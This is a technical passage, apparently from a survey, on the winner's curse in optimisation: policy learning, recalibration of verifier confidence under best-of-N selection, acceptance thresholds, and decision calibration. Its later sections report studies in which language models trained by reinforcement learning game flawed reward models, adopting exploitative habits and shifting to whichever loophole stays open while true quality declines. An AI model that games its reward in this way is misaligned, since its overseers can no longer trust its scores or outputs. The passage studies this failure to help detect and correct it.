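The trial shows that matching can raise employment, though by much less than the 73% predicted for Switzerland in 2018. The winner's curse may explain part of the difference, but the trial also measured employment differently, and its models had no information on education or work experience. Nationality quotas ruled out many promising matches, each group could use only half of the available places, and the pandemic made the older training data less relevant. Because the country, models and outcome all differed from those in the American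 study, the trial cannot measure how accurate the American estimate was.

### Choosing policies whose gains can be verified

Trials are slow, and inverse probability weighting is often too noisy to confirm that a policy works. Some researchers therefore change how the optimiser chooses, so that it favours policies whose gains existing data can confirm. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) consider both a policy's predicted gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error it will have under this weighting. A policy with a high expected z-score is likely to pass a significance test on held-out data.

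For a choice between treating and not treating, their method starts from the probabilities in the historical data and shifts each person's probability by an amount proportional to

predicted effect of treatment / variance of the weighted estimate of that effect

until it reaches 0 or 1. The policy therefore changes most for people with large and precisely measurable effects. For the others it stays close to the old random assignment, so their noisy outcomes largely cancel out of the comparison between the two policies.

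Suppose treatment raises the outcome of each of two patients from −1 to 1, and the old policy gave each a 50% chance of receiving it. The standard deviation of outcomes is 0.1 for one patient and 1 for the other. Treating both gives an expected total gain of 2 over the old policy, with a z-score of about 2. The policy with the highest z-score treats the more predictable patient for certain and the other with a probability of 50.5%. Its z-score is about 10, but its expected gain is only 1.01. An analyst can also choose a policy between these two, with a larger expected gain than the second but a lower z-score.

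The three researchers tested the method on an experiment in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. They trained random forests on 70% of the patients. The forests predicted that vaccinations would increase by 20% if each patient received the message with the highest prediction. A weighted estimate from the remaining patients showed an increase of only 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Only about 4.5% of those patients had received the message that this policy would have sent them. An inference-aware policy achieved a similar increase that was significant at the 95% level, and a more cautious one achieved about half the increase but was significant at the 99% level.

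The forests' predictions for these cautious policies were also far too high, so the method does not remove the model's bias, but it does allow weighting to measure the real gain more precisely. The reported significance may be somewhat overstated, because Bastani and colleagues evaluated a range of policies on the held-out patients and appear to have picked their two examples afterwards, which is another selection. For practical use, they recommend fixing a single policy before the test.

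Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, use a different rule, which picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound:

lower bound = estimated value − q × standard error

They set q high enough that all the policies' bounds hold at once with 95% probability, so the chosen policy's bound needs no further correction, as with Bonferroni intervals. With ten independent, normally distributed estimates, q is about 2.57. A policy with an estimate of 10 and a standard error of 3 then has a lower bound of 2.3, while one with an estimate of 8 and a standard error of 1 has a lower bound of 5.4. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the second policy and can report with 95% confidence that its value is at least 5.4.

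Caution of this kind can also reduce regret. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that when the optimiser takes the highest estimate, the guaranteed limit on regret depends on the noisiest estimate. With a large enough penalty for noise, the limit depends instead on how precisely the data measure the best policy. The penalised rule can still miss an excellent policy if the data measure it poorly. When the researchers applied the rule to allocating public money among American social programmes, using estimates from randomised trials, it spread the budget over several programmes instead of giving everything to the one with the highest estimated benefit per dollar.

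The guarantee assumes that the errors are centred on zero, as they are for a well-run trial or for weighting with known probabilities. The errors of a misspecified or heavily regularised model may not be centred on zero. In the example of the line fitted to a peak, the data are unlimited and the standard error is zero, so the lower bound for the worthless action equals its predicted value, and the cautious rule also picks that action.

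## Recalibrating predictions and then choosing the highest

A misspecified model can predict a value near 100 for a worthless action, but an analyst with records of how such predictions turned out can correct them without changing the model. Recalibration replaces each prediction with the average outcome observed for predictions like it. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, recalibration changes the 90% to 75%. The corrected predictions are right on average over all cases of the same kind. An optimiser acts only on the highest of them, and whether those are also right on average depends on how the options are related.

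### How recalibration works

Most recalibration methods deal with predicted probabilities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst leaves the model as it is, collects its predictions on held-out data with known outcomes, and fits a map from those predictions to corrected ones. Suppose a model gave the same number of held-out answers at each of four confidence levels:

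| Model's confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 50% | 65% | 61% | 85% |
| Isotonic regression | 50% | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Binning divides the predictions into ranges and replaces each prediction with the success rate in its range. With one range per column, it would rank the answers with 80% confidence below those with 70%, although the difference may be due to chance. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting map that never decreases. It merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order, so both middle groups get 63%.

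Temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities with a single number. A model that chooses among several answers usually computes a raw score z for each one and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer k = exp(zₖ/T) / sum over all answers j of exp(zⱼ/T)

The analyst picks the temperature T that makes the held-out outcomes most probable. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, so a predicted probability of 90% becomes 75%.

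Simple recalibration maps need less data. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) recalibrated a model that picks from a list of options, such as categories for customer requests. Temperature scaling was close to its best with 10 labelled texts for each type of question, whereas isotonic regression needed about 80. In nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps did better than binning. They fitted and tested the maps on complete sets of cases, so their results do not measure how well the maps work for cases an optimiser has chosen.

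### The same choice with a different number

If an analyst applies the same strictly increasing map to every option's value estimate, the same option still has the highest estimate. The optimiser therefore makes the same choice, so regret stays the same and only the expected disappointment changes. This happened when the firm with 200 projects relabelled its estimates of 5, 15 and 25 as 10, 15 and 20. If a model's highest estimate is for a worthless action, a strictly increasing map can lower that estimate, but the optimiser still chooses the action.

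The choice can change if the map creates ties, as isotonic regression does when it merges groups. The optimiser must then break them another way, such as by using the original estimates. *Calibration in Context* (2026) replaces the flat pieces of the map with sloping lines, which preserves more of the model's ability to tell cases apart. In the extreme case, the map ties every option by giving each one the population average. Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that such predictions are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing.

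The choice can also change if the map applies to only one part of the value. Suppose a firm can bid for a contract worth 100 with a 90% chance of success, or for one worth 140 with a 60% chance. The expected values are 90 and 84, so it prefers the first. Recalibrating with a temperature of 2 lowers the chances to 75% and 55%. The expected values become 75 and 77, so the second contract is now better.

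Temperature scaling never changes which answer to a question has the highest probability, but it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose a model gives 60% to one of the two possible answers to a question. For another question with 20 possible answers, it gives 62% to one and 2% to each of the others. At a temperature of 2, the 60% becomes 55% but the 62% becomes 23%, because the 19 small probabilities all grow. Corrections that differ between groups of options, such as a separate temperature for each type of question, can also reorder options.

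### Independent options

A calibrated estimate is still right on average for the winner if each option is an independent draw from the population on which the analyst fitted the recalibration map. Winners with a calibrated estimate of 15, for example, won because their rivals had lower estimates, but the rivals' estimates carry no information about the winners' true values. These winners are therefore worth 15 on average, just like other options with that estimate. The expected disappointment is zero for any number of options.

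*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from online advertising, where a platform predicts how often people will click on each ad and selects the ad with the highest prediction. Two ads both have a true click rate of 50%, and the model predicts either 60% or 40% for each, with equal probability. As in Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high on average, here 55%. If the platform showed many such ads at random, those predicted at 60% and those predicted at 40% would both get clicks half the time. Recalibration would then change every prediction to 50%, so the winner's estimate would no longer be too high.

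In practice the platform has click data only for ads that won in the past. Fan and colleagues therefore estimate the correction from the noise in the predictions. They retrain the model several times, measure how much the score of the same ad varies, and pull every ad's score towards the average, keeping only this share of its distance from it:

1 − (variance between retrained models / variance of scores across ads)

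This is the share h from the shrinkage formula, estimated without any outcomes. The share is the same for every ad, so the ranking does not change. The correction accounts for errors that differ between retrained models, but not for errors they all share.

### Questions that share a hidden difficulty

An AI system often generates N candidate answers to a question, and a second model, called a verifier, scores each one by how likely it is to be right. Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest score. The candidates are not independent, because if the question is hard, all of them are more likely to be wrong.

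Suppose a verifier scores one answer to each of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gives a high score to 80 of the answers to easy questions, of which 72 (90%) are right, and to 20 of the answers to hard questions, of which 8 (40%) are right. In total, 80 of the 100 high-scoring answers are right, so a calibrated verifier would give each of them an 80% chance of being right.

Best-of-N returns a high-scoring answer whenever at least one of the N candidates has a high score. The probability of this is 1 − 0.2ᴺ for an easy question and 1 − 0.8ᴺ for a hard one:

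| Number of candidates, N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions with a high-scoring winner | 80% | 96% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard questions with a high-scoring winner | 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% | 100% |
| **Accuracy of high-scoring winners** | 80% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 65% |

With enough candidates, almost every hard question produces at least one high-scoring answer. The share of high-scoring winners that come from hard questions rises from a fifth to a half. The verifier has not changed, and its high-scoring winners are still right 90% of the time on easy questions. But they are right only 40% of the time on hard ones, so their overall accuracy falls to 65%.

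Choosing the most confident of several answers can raise accuracy while making the reported confidence less reliable. Suppose that low-scoring answers are right 50% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, or 18% overall. A single answer is then right 49% of the time, and its calibrated confidence also averages 49%. The most confident of eight answers to the same question is right 62% of the time, but its reported confidence averages 75%. If the system had instead chosen the most confident of eight answers to unrelated questions, the high-scoring answers it chose would still have been right 80% of the time.

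The reported 80% is 10 points too low for easy questions and 40 points too high for hard ones, and these errors cancel only in the original mix of questions. Khan and Misri found a similar cancellation in tests on 1,065 synthetic texts labelled by a language model. The model's confidence was 22 points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. The average calibration error was 7.3 points when they pooled all the questions, but 14.3 when they measured each type separately and averaged the results. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled error to 17.3, because the types needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each type lowered the average across types from 14.3 to 7.3. An analyst can make this correction by counting a question's options, but usually can't tell how difficult the question is.

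### Why accuracy at a fixed score cannot rise

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, prove a general version of this result. Under three assumptions, the accuracy of winners with a given score can only fall or stay the same as N grows:

- Candidates for questions of equal difficulty are independent draws from the same distribution of scores and correctness, with no tied scores.
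- Among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are at least as likely to be right.
- Answers to easier questions are no more likely to fall below any given score.

A winner has score s when one candidate scores s and the other N − 1 score lower. If a single answer to a given question scores below s with probability F, the others all do so with probability Fᴺ⁻¹. Adding a candidate multiplies this probability by F, which is smaller for easy questions than for hard ones. The proportion of hard questions among winners with score s therefore rises, and the average accuracy of those winners stays the same or falls. If the verifier was calibrated for single answers, its confidence in the winner is then either still right or too high.

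If we knew how hard a question was, learning that an answer had won would add nothing to what its score already shows. The decline comes entirely from the changing mix of questions, and it can be large when the winning score is moderately high. For example, the best of 32 answers is unlikely to score only 85% on an easy question.

The StartLux-Decision paper (October 2026) introduces a family of models that assign probabilities to possible answers, and tests nine verifiers, including three of its own, on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks. Single answers to which one of these verifiers gave a confidence of 80% to 90% were right 92% of the time. After best-of-32, winners in the same range were right only 78% of the time. Because the scores were too low for single answers, ordinary recalibration would have raised them to about 92%, 14 points too high for the winners.

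The researchers also recalibrated verifiers on single answers and then chose the answer with the highest score. With 16 candidates, confidence in the chosen answers was too high for 111 of 113 combinations of an answer generator and a verifier. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

To test the assumption about easier questions, they used the average score of the rival answers as a rough measure of easiness. Among answers scored 80% to 90%, 75.6% were right when that average was low, 93.4% when it was in the middle range and 98.3% when it was high. This pattern fits the assumption but does not prove it, because the rivals' scores measure easiness only indirectly.

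### Fitting the calibration to the selection rule

The remedy is to fit the map on the answers that the deployed rule returns. The analyst runs best-of-N on questions with known answers, keeps only the winners, and measures how often they are right at each score. In the invented example with eight candidates, the corrected confidence for a high score is 67%. This is right on average for the best of eight, but too low for the best of two. It also covers very different cases, which the number of high-scoring candidates helps to tell apart:

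| High-scoring answers out of eight | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the winner | 40% | 43% | 65% | 87% | 90% |

A lone high score among eight answers almost always comes from a hard question, because an easy one would normally produce several.

Zhuang and colleagues therefore use the signals that determined the selection as inputs to their correction. For best-of-N, they fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the winning answer is right from its confidence, the average score of the candidates, N and log N. They then adjust the regression's output with isotonic regression. The correction comes after the choice, so it changes the reported confidence but not the winning answer.

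They also prove a condition under which predictions stay calibrated after selection. Suppose a prediction is right on average among cases with the same predicted value and the same selection signals. If the predicted value and these signals determine whether the rule returns an option, knowing that the rule returned it adds no information, so the prediction stays right on average. This is also why the Bayesian adjustment works only if it uses all the estimates. In practice, an average score contains less information than all the individual scores, and the data are limited, so the fitted map meets this condition only approximately.

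The same method applies to rules that send uncertain cases to a larger model or let a model reason for longer about them. These rules also select, because they pick cases with low initial confidence. The result can be overconfidence or underconfidence, since on some tasks these cases benefit most from further reasoning. Across 184 settings with four types of rule, average confidence minus accuracy ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 percentage points with conventional calibration, and from −2.7 to +2.1 points with calibration fitted to the rule.

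The correction was less complete for System Switch, another developer's system in which a fast model hands uncertain decisions to a slower one. Using its public records, Zhuang and colleagues found that the gaps on these uncertain decisions ranged from −10.7 to +18.1 points before the correction and from −7.4 to +4.4 points afterwards.

Another approach is to let the verifier compare all the candidates from the start. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that takes all the other answers into account when estimating each answer's chance of being right. Its confidence in its best-of-64 picks was more accurate than that of verifiers that score answers one at a time. The same design had no such advantage when restricted to single answers, so the improvement came from comparing candidates. Comparing them can also change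 which answer is picked. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the verifier's picks were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. But the verifier needs access to the internal states of the model that wrote the answers, which an outside user may not have.

Some confidence scores already involve choosing an answer before any verifier is used. A system may ask a model the same question several times, return the most frequent answer, and report its frequency as the confidence. If the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one in ten attempts has an average frequency of 62%, although its probability is only 50%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) suggests measuring the frequency on new attempts that weren't used to choose the answer, which is a form of sample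 splitting.

### Acceptance thresholds

Many systems act on an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and send the rest to a person. To keep errors among the accepted answers below 5%, an operator can test a series of thresholds on labelled cases, from the strictest to the loosest. A threshold passes if the accepted answers contain so few errors that the operator can be 95% confident of meeting the target. The operator stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

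Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds on single answers in this way and applied them to best-of-16. The error rate exceeded the 5% target in 44 of 67 combinations of generator and verifier, but in none when they set the thresholds on best-of-16 winners instead. For their own three verifiers with best-of-32, thresholds set on single answers gave error rates of 7.6% to 10.1%, while thresholds set on winners gave 3.5% to 4.3%.

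Setting the threshold on winners can make a system accept very few answers. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested two verifiers on each of two language models, using 74 or 122 labelled problems to set the thresholds. When the thresholds were set on single answers, the error rate among accepted best-of-32 answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four model–verifier pairs. Setting them on winners restored the guarantee, but in the same three pairs the system accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average. With so few labelled problems, a threshold seldom passes unless the error rate is far below the target.

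One of the verifiers in Balaji's tests also selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew beyond two. The accuracy of its selections fell by 3.3 points from its peak at best-of-2, though the uncertainty was large. Applying the same strictly increasing function to all its scores could not have prevented this, because the same answers would still have had the highest scores.

A map fitted to the selection rule can still fail on new kinds of questions. When Zhuang and colleagues applied their maps to datasets they had not used for fitting, the confidence was up to 6.1 points too high. A change in the mix of questions is one possible cause. If the share of hard questions in the invented example rose from 50% to 80%, high-scoring winners of best-of-8 would be right 52% of the time. A map based only on the winner's score would still give 67%, but one that also used the number of high-scoring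 answers would give 53% on average, because hard questions produce fewer high scores. The second map would not account for a change in how often high-scoring answers to hard questions are right. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a new type of task, a new answer generator or a different number of candidates may require refitting both the map and the threshold.

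## Whether a corrected optimiser moves to other ranges of estimates

Correcting an estimate can lead the optimiser to choose an option whose estimate nobody has corrected. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every estimate cannot do this, because it preserves the ranking. The ranking can change if the correction differs between ranges of estimates, between groups of options or with the precision of each estimate. The optimiser may then choose from a range it rarely chose from before, where there are few records of how chosen options turned out.

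### The same ranking with a fixed threshold

An increasing map can reduce the average error while making the worst overestimates larger. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) asked language models to judge computer programs without running them, then ran the programs' tests to find the true scores. They fitted an isotonic map to the results for half the problems, and on the other half it cut the average error by 30%. But the judges usually scored programs too low, so the map raised most scores, including those of bad programs that a judge had overrated. For the most overrated programs, the average overestimate rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

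Correcting estimates with an increasing map changes which options a system accepts if it accepts every option above a fixed threshold. Suppose a system acts on yes-or-no answers with a confidence of at least 80% and sends the rest to a person. If the model is overconfident and the analyst corrects it with a temperature of 2, only a raw confidence of 94% or more reaches 80% after the correction, so answers between 80% and 94% now go to a person. If the model is underconfident and the right temperature is 0.5, a raw confidence of 67% is enough, so the system starts acting on answers between 67% and 80% that it used to send to a person. An analyst whose records cover only the answers the system acted on has no data between 67% and 80% and must extrapolate the correction to that range.

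A change in the pool of options has a similar effect. Arbuzov simulated 100 candidates for 10 places, with the candidates' average quality drifting unnoticed. Taking the ten highest scores always captured 96% of the quality a perfectly informed chooser would have obtained. With a threshold fixed in advance, that share fell from 85% to 64% as the pool drifted, mostly because places stayed empty.

Treating groups of answers separately can move acceptance to a lower range of initial confidence. Zhuang and colleagues built models that answer immediately if their initial confidence is at least 90% and otherwise reason first. With a target error rate of 5%, they could accept only 2% of the smallest model's answers, because too many of its confident immediate answers were wrong. When they accepted only answers that followed reasoning, the share rose to 23%, and the model's initial confidence had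 been below 90% for all of these answers.

### Three ranges corrected one at a time

Suppose a model sorts options into three ranges and predicts a success rate for each range: 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. The true rates are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.72. In each round, the optimiser chooses many options from the range with the highest prediction. The analyst then replaces that prediction with the observed success rate and leaves the other two unchanged.

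| Round | Label of first range | Label of second range | Label of third range | Range chosen | True rate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | First | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Second | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Third | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Third | 0.72 | 0 |

After each of the first two corrections, the optimiser moves to a range with an uncorrected error. The process stops because there are only three ranges, their true rates never change, and each needs at most one correction. Regret falls from 0.12 to 0.02 and then to zero.

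An analyst with outcomes from all three ranges could have corrected every label at once and chosen the third range immediately. Isotonic regression would not have worked, because the true rates are in the opposite order to the labels. With equal numbers of cases in each range, it would give all three an estimate of 0.67. If the optimiser broke the tie by the original labels, it would keep choosing the first range, and its estimate would still be 0.07 too high.

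The overestimate can grow from one round to the next. If the labels are the same but the true rates are 0.78, 0.50 and 0.72, the optimiser starts with the first range, which is the best one, though its label is 0.12 too high. Once the analyst lowers that label to 0.78, the second range has the highest label, and the overestimate there is 0.30. The optimiser returns to the first range only after the second correction, so correcting the label of the best range leads to a round at a true rate of 0.50 instead of 0.78.

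The process also doesn't find ranges that the model underestimates. If the table had a fourth range with a label of 0.65 and a true rate of 0.85, the optimiser would still settle on the third, with an accurate forecast and a regret of 0.13.

### True rates that depend on the competition

In these examples, the true rate for a range does not depend on which other candidates are available. But as with best-of-N, the presence of rival candidates can be a sign that a question is hard. Suppose each round contains 300 questions, and every question has a candidate answer from the first range, which is right 60% of the time. Of these questions, 100 also have an answer from the second range, another 100 also have one from the third, and the remaining 100, which are harder, have answers from all three ranges.

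| | Only this range present besides the first | Second and third both present | All questions with an answer from this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second range | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Third range | 82% | 62% | 72% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the labels never settle. This time the analyst updates the label of every range from which the optimiser chose answers:

| Round | Label of first range | Label of second range | Label of third range | Highest label | True rate of the answers chosen from it | Overestimate |
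|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | First | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Second | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 | Third | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Second | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 | Third | 0.72 | 0.10 |

In round 2 the optimiser chooses an answer from the second range whenever there is one. It uses the third range only for the easier questions that have no answer from the second, and those choices are right 82% of the time. The analyst therefore raises the third range's label to 0.82, making it the highest. The optimiser then chooses from the third range on hard questions too, and the range's success rate drops to 72%. The second range is now used only for easy questions, so its label goes back up to 0.80, and the two ranges keep alternating as the one with the highest label.

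Using all past outcomes instead of only the latest round makes the swings smaller, but from the fourth round on, the estimates in the leading range are still about 0.02 to 0.05 too high on average. Separate labels for questions with and without a rival answer would remove this overestimate. In general, a correction is complete only if the corrected estimates are right on average for the options chosen by using them. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into its procedure.

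### Over-optimised reward models

The best-studied loops of this kind involve reward models, which score the outputs of AI systems and usually learn from people's comparisons of answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model to produce answers with high scores. This optimisation is powerful, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it can lead the language model to outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons.

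In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when such training goes on for a long time. Human feedback is expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in its place and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. When they optimised against a smaller model, the score it gave kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

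The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work found the same pattern with other methods and model sizes. The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In a medical example in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score used for training climbed to 72%, but true quality peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600.

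Which answers a reward model misranks matters more than how many it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the ranking of the best answers with ones that reverse the ranking of the worst. Misranking the best answers does little harm under light optimisation but makes quality collapse under heavy optimisation. A reward model that ranks good answers correctly can guide training well even if it misranks bad ones.

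True quality does not always fall, though. Reddy M and Karmakar let learned verifiers choose among up to 4,096 candidate programs. In a small artificial programming language, a simple verifier's choices got worse beyond about 500 candidates. In a richer language, the quality of the same type of verifier's choices levelled off, and a stronger verifier's choices kept improving, but by less than a perfect verifier's would have.

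### Retraining the reward model

Developers often respond by collecting new feedback on the optimised model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this process for four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the reward models that learned from it had 70 or 160 million. In each round the researchers collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

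The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when training took the language model far from its starting point. In the fourth, it stayed positive at the same distance if each round restarted from the original language model. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as pooling does in the three-range example. Language models had trouble recovering when training continued from an over-optimised version. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

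These results show that errors shrink but persist, not whether the remaining errors concern the same kinds of answers as before. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. A second language model searched the replies for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. One was starting with "Okay". The share of replies that did so rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel test on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

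The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons that favoured replies without the listed habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. When they trained a language model against it, quality on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The bad habits in this run were mostly different from those in the first. The change did not show in the reward model's accuracy on its test set, which was 78.5% before the retraining and 78.6% after.

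Part of the difference between the two lists may be chance, since a language model compiled them from samples of replies. But when Baldo and colleagues kept the original type of reward model and trained on longer conversations, the new list partly overlapped with the first. This suggests that the retraining changed which errors the optimiser found. Their own remedy is to look for new habits every five training steps and penalise them at once. The average benchmark score late in training was 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them.

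*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a more controlled version of the same shift. The reward had three known kinds of loophole, and when the researchers closed any two, the model's exploitation concentrated on the one still open. Exploitation nearly stopped after 80 steps with a correct reward, but when the researchers restored the original reward, it returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

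A repair can also fail under more optimisation than was tried when making it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes repairs to reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired functions performed almost as well as possible. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair.

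### Whether a correction carries over

In the three-range example, correcting one label does not change the others. In a learned model, the same parameters produce all the predictions, so retraining it on the options just chosen also changes its estimates for untried options, making them more or less accurate. Whether the error moves therefore depends on how well the correction generalises to those options.

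Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that correction may come too late, because by the time a reward model has corrected an overestimate, the optimiser has moved on to other outputs that the model misjudges. In their simulation, a small neural network learned the value of points in a ten-dimensional space while an optimiser searched for the best one. When the network kept only the latest 50 points, the optimiser was still far from the best point after 4,000 rounds. Using a larger network or keeping all past data largely solved the problem, but keeping 500 points did not reliably help. The errors shifted because the network was too simple or kept too little data, and were not an inevitable result of retraining.

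Reddy M and Karmakar measured a verifier's error over successive rounds. In each round the verifier picked the 32 most promising of 512 programs, the researchers ran those programs, and the verifier was retrained on the results. Over ten rounds its average error on the chosen programs fell from 0.101 to 0.075, and the true score of its top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. A verifier that was never retrained kept an error of about 0.10, and the true score of its top choice fell to 0.125.

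Another test used a search procedure designed to exploit the shift. It detected each retraining of the verifier and moved to kinds of programs that nobody had yet checked. Its programs' scores ended up 0.26 too high against a fixed verifier, but only 0.04 too high against the retrained one. In this setting, corrections carried over to the unchecked kinds of programs well enough that moving to them did not help.

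They carried over less well to programs written by people for many different problems. Retraining improved the verifier's choices, raising the true score of the chosen programs from zero to 0.153, but its error on them increased because it now chose more valuable programs that were harder to assess. This is the same shift as in the three-range example, with a larger error at the new location.

A further experiment used reinforcement learning on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the reward models learned from new labels every 25 steps, for a tenth of the latest programs. The true score is the result of running the tests:

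| Reward during training | Reward at the end | True score at the end | Highest true score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Reward model retrained on a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Reward model retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Retraining on test results cut the final overestimate from 0.55 to 0.13. Retraining on another model's judgements cut it only to 0.24, because those judgements also contained errors. These figures come from one run per method. Even the model trained directly on the test results fell well below its peak, so errors in the reward cannot explain the other models' whole decline. Reddy M and Karmakar had hoped to use the error on the checked programs as a warning sign, but over 15 retrainings it bore almost no relation to the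 actual overestimate.

There is still little direct evidence that overestimates move from one range of estimates to another. Wolf and colleagues tracked the overall gap, Baldo and colleagues sorted errors by the habits in the replies, and Reddy M and Karmakar inferred the move on human-written programs from the rising error. A direct test would compare estimates with outcomes in each range after every round, including ranges the optimiser had not yet reached.

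### Model-guided design

Researchers who design proteins or materials follow a similar loop. They use a surrogate, a model that predicts the result of an expensive measurement, to help pick candidates. They then measure the candidates in a laboratory or a detailed simulation and update the surrogate with the results before the next round.

The designers in this loop can report measurements instead of predictions, a safeguard that a single choice lacks. The procedure in *Multi-Objective Protein Optimization via Modular Diffusion Steering* (2026) retrains its surrogates in every round but selects the final proteins by their observed values. The surrogates' overestimates can waste measurements on poor candidates, but they don't enter the final forecast. If the measurements are noisy, the winner's curse still applies unless the designers measure the winner again.

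Comparing errors between rounds is difficult because the measurements can shift. *ProteinGuide* (2025) describes a two-round project in which each model designed 944 proteins for the second round. Alongside these, the researchers remeasured 112 first-round proteins, chosen to cover the full range of earlier results, and used them to convert between the two rounds' scales. Without such controls, a change in laboratory conditions could look like a change in the surrogate's error.

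Simulations avoid this difficulty because the true values are known. *ProSpero* (2025) tests a protein-design method with surrogates that contain random noise and overrate poor proteins. The method still found better proteins than most of its competitors, but the test evaluates the final designs and does not track whether the surrogates' errors moved to other ranges of estimates.

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) comes closer to measuring how selection affects reliability. The researchers adapted a surrogate for simulations of plasma stability in fusion reactors to a new family of designs, running new simulations in rounds and retraining the surrogate after each round. When they picked the simulations at random, the surrogate's error bars contained the true value 93% to 94% of the time on average. When they picked the cases where the surrogate was least certain,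 the average was 90% to 93%, and one repetition fell to 81%. Picking the highest predictions would be a harder test, because it favours overestimates, whereas picking uncertain cases brings in errors in both directions.

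## Calibration for the decisions that predictions cause

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed decision calibration, a condition meant to keep predictions reliable for the options chosen by using them. It groups cases by the action that the predictions lead to, and requires the average prediction in each group to equal the average outcome.

Full calibration requires predictions to match outcomes on average in every group of cases with exactly the same predictions. If a model rates ten options on a ten-point scale, there are ten billion possible sets of ratings, and no analyst has enough records to check them all. Decision calibration requires this match in only ten groups, one for each option the optimiser might choose.

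### What decision calibration guarantees

Let f be the predictions in a case and y the outcomes. Each is a list of numbers, such as the value of every option or the probability of every disease. In a slightly stronger version by Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, decision calibration requires for every action a that

average of (y − f) over the cases in which f leads to action a = 0

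Suppose that the payoff from each action is linear in y, as an expected payoff is in probabilities. Then two guarantees follow for the cases in which the decision-maker chose action a:

1. With linear payoffs, the average payoff depends only on the average outcome. The average prediction equals the average outcome, so the payoff that the predictions promised for a equals the realised payoff on average.
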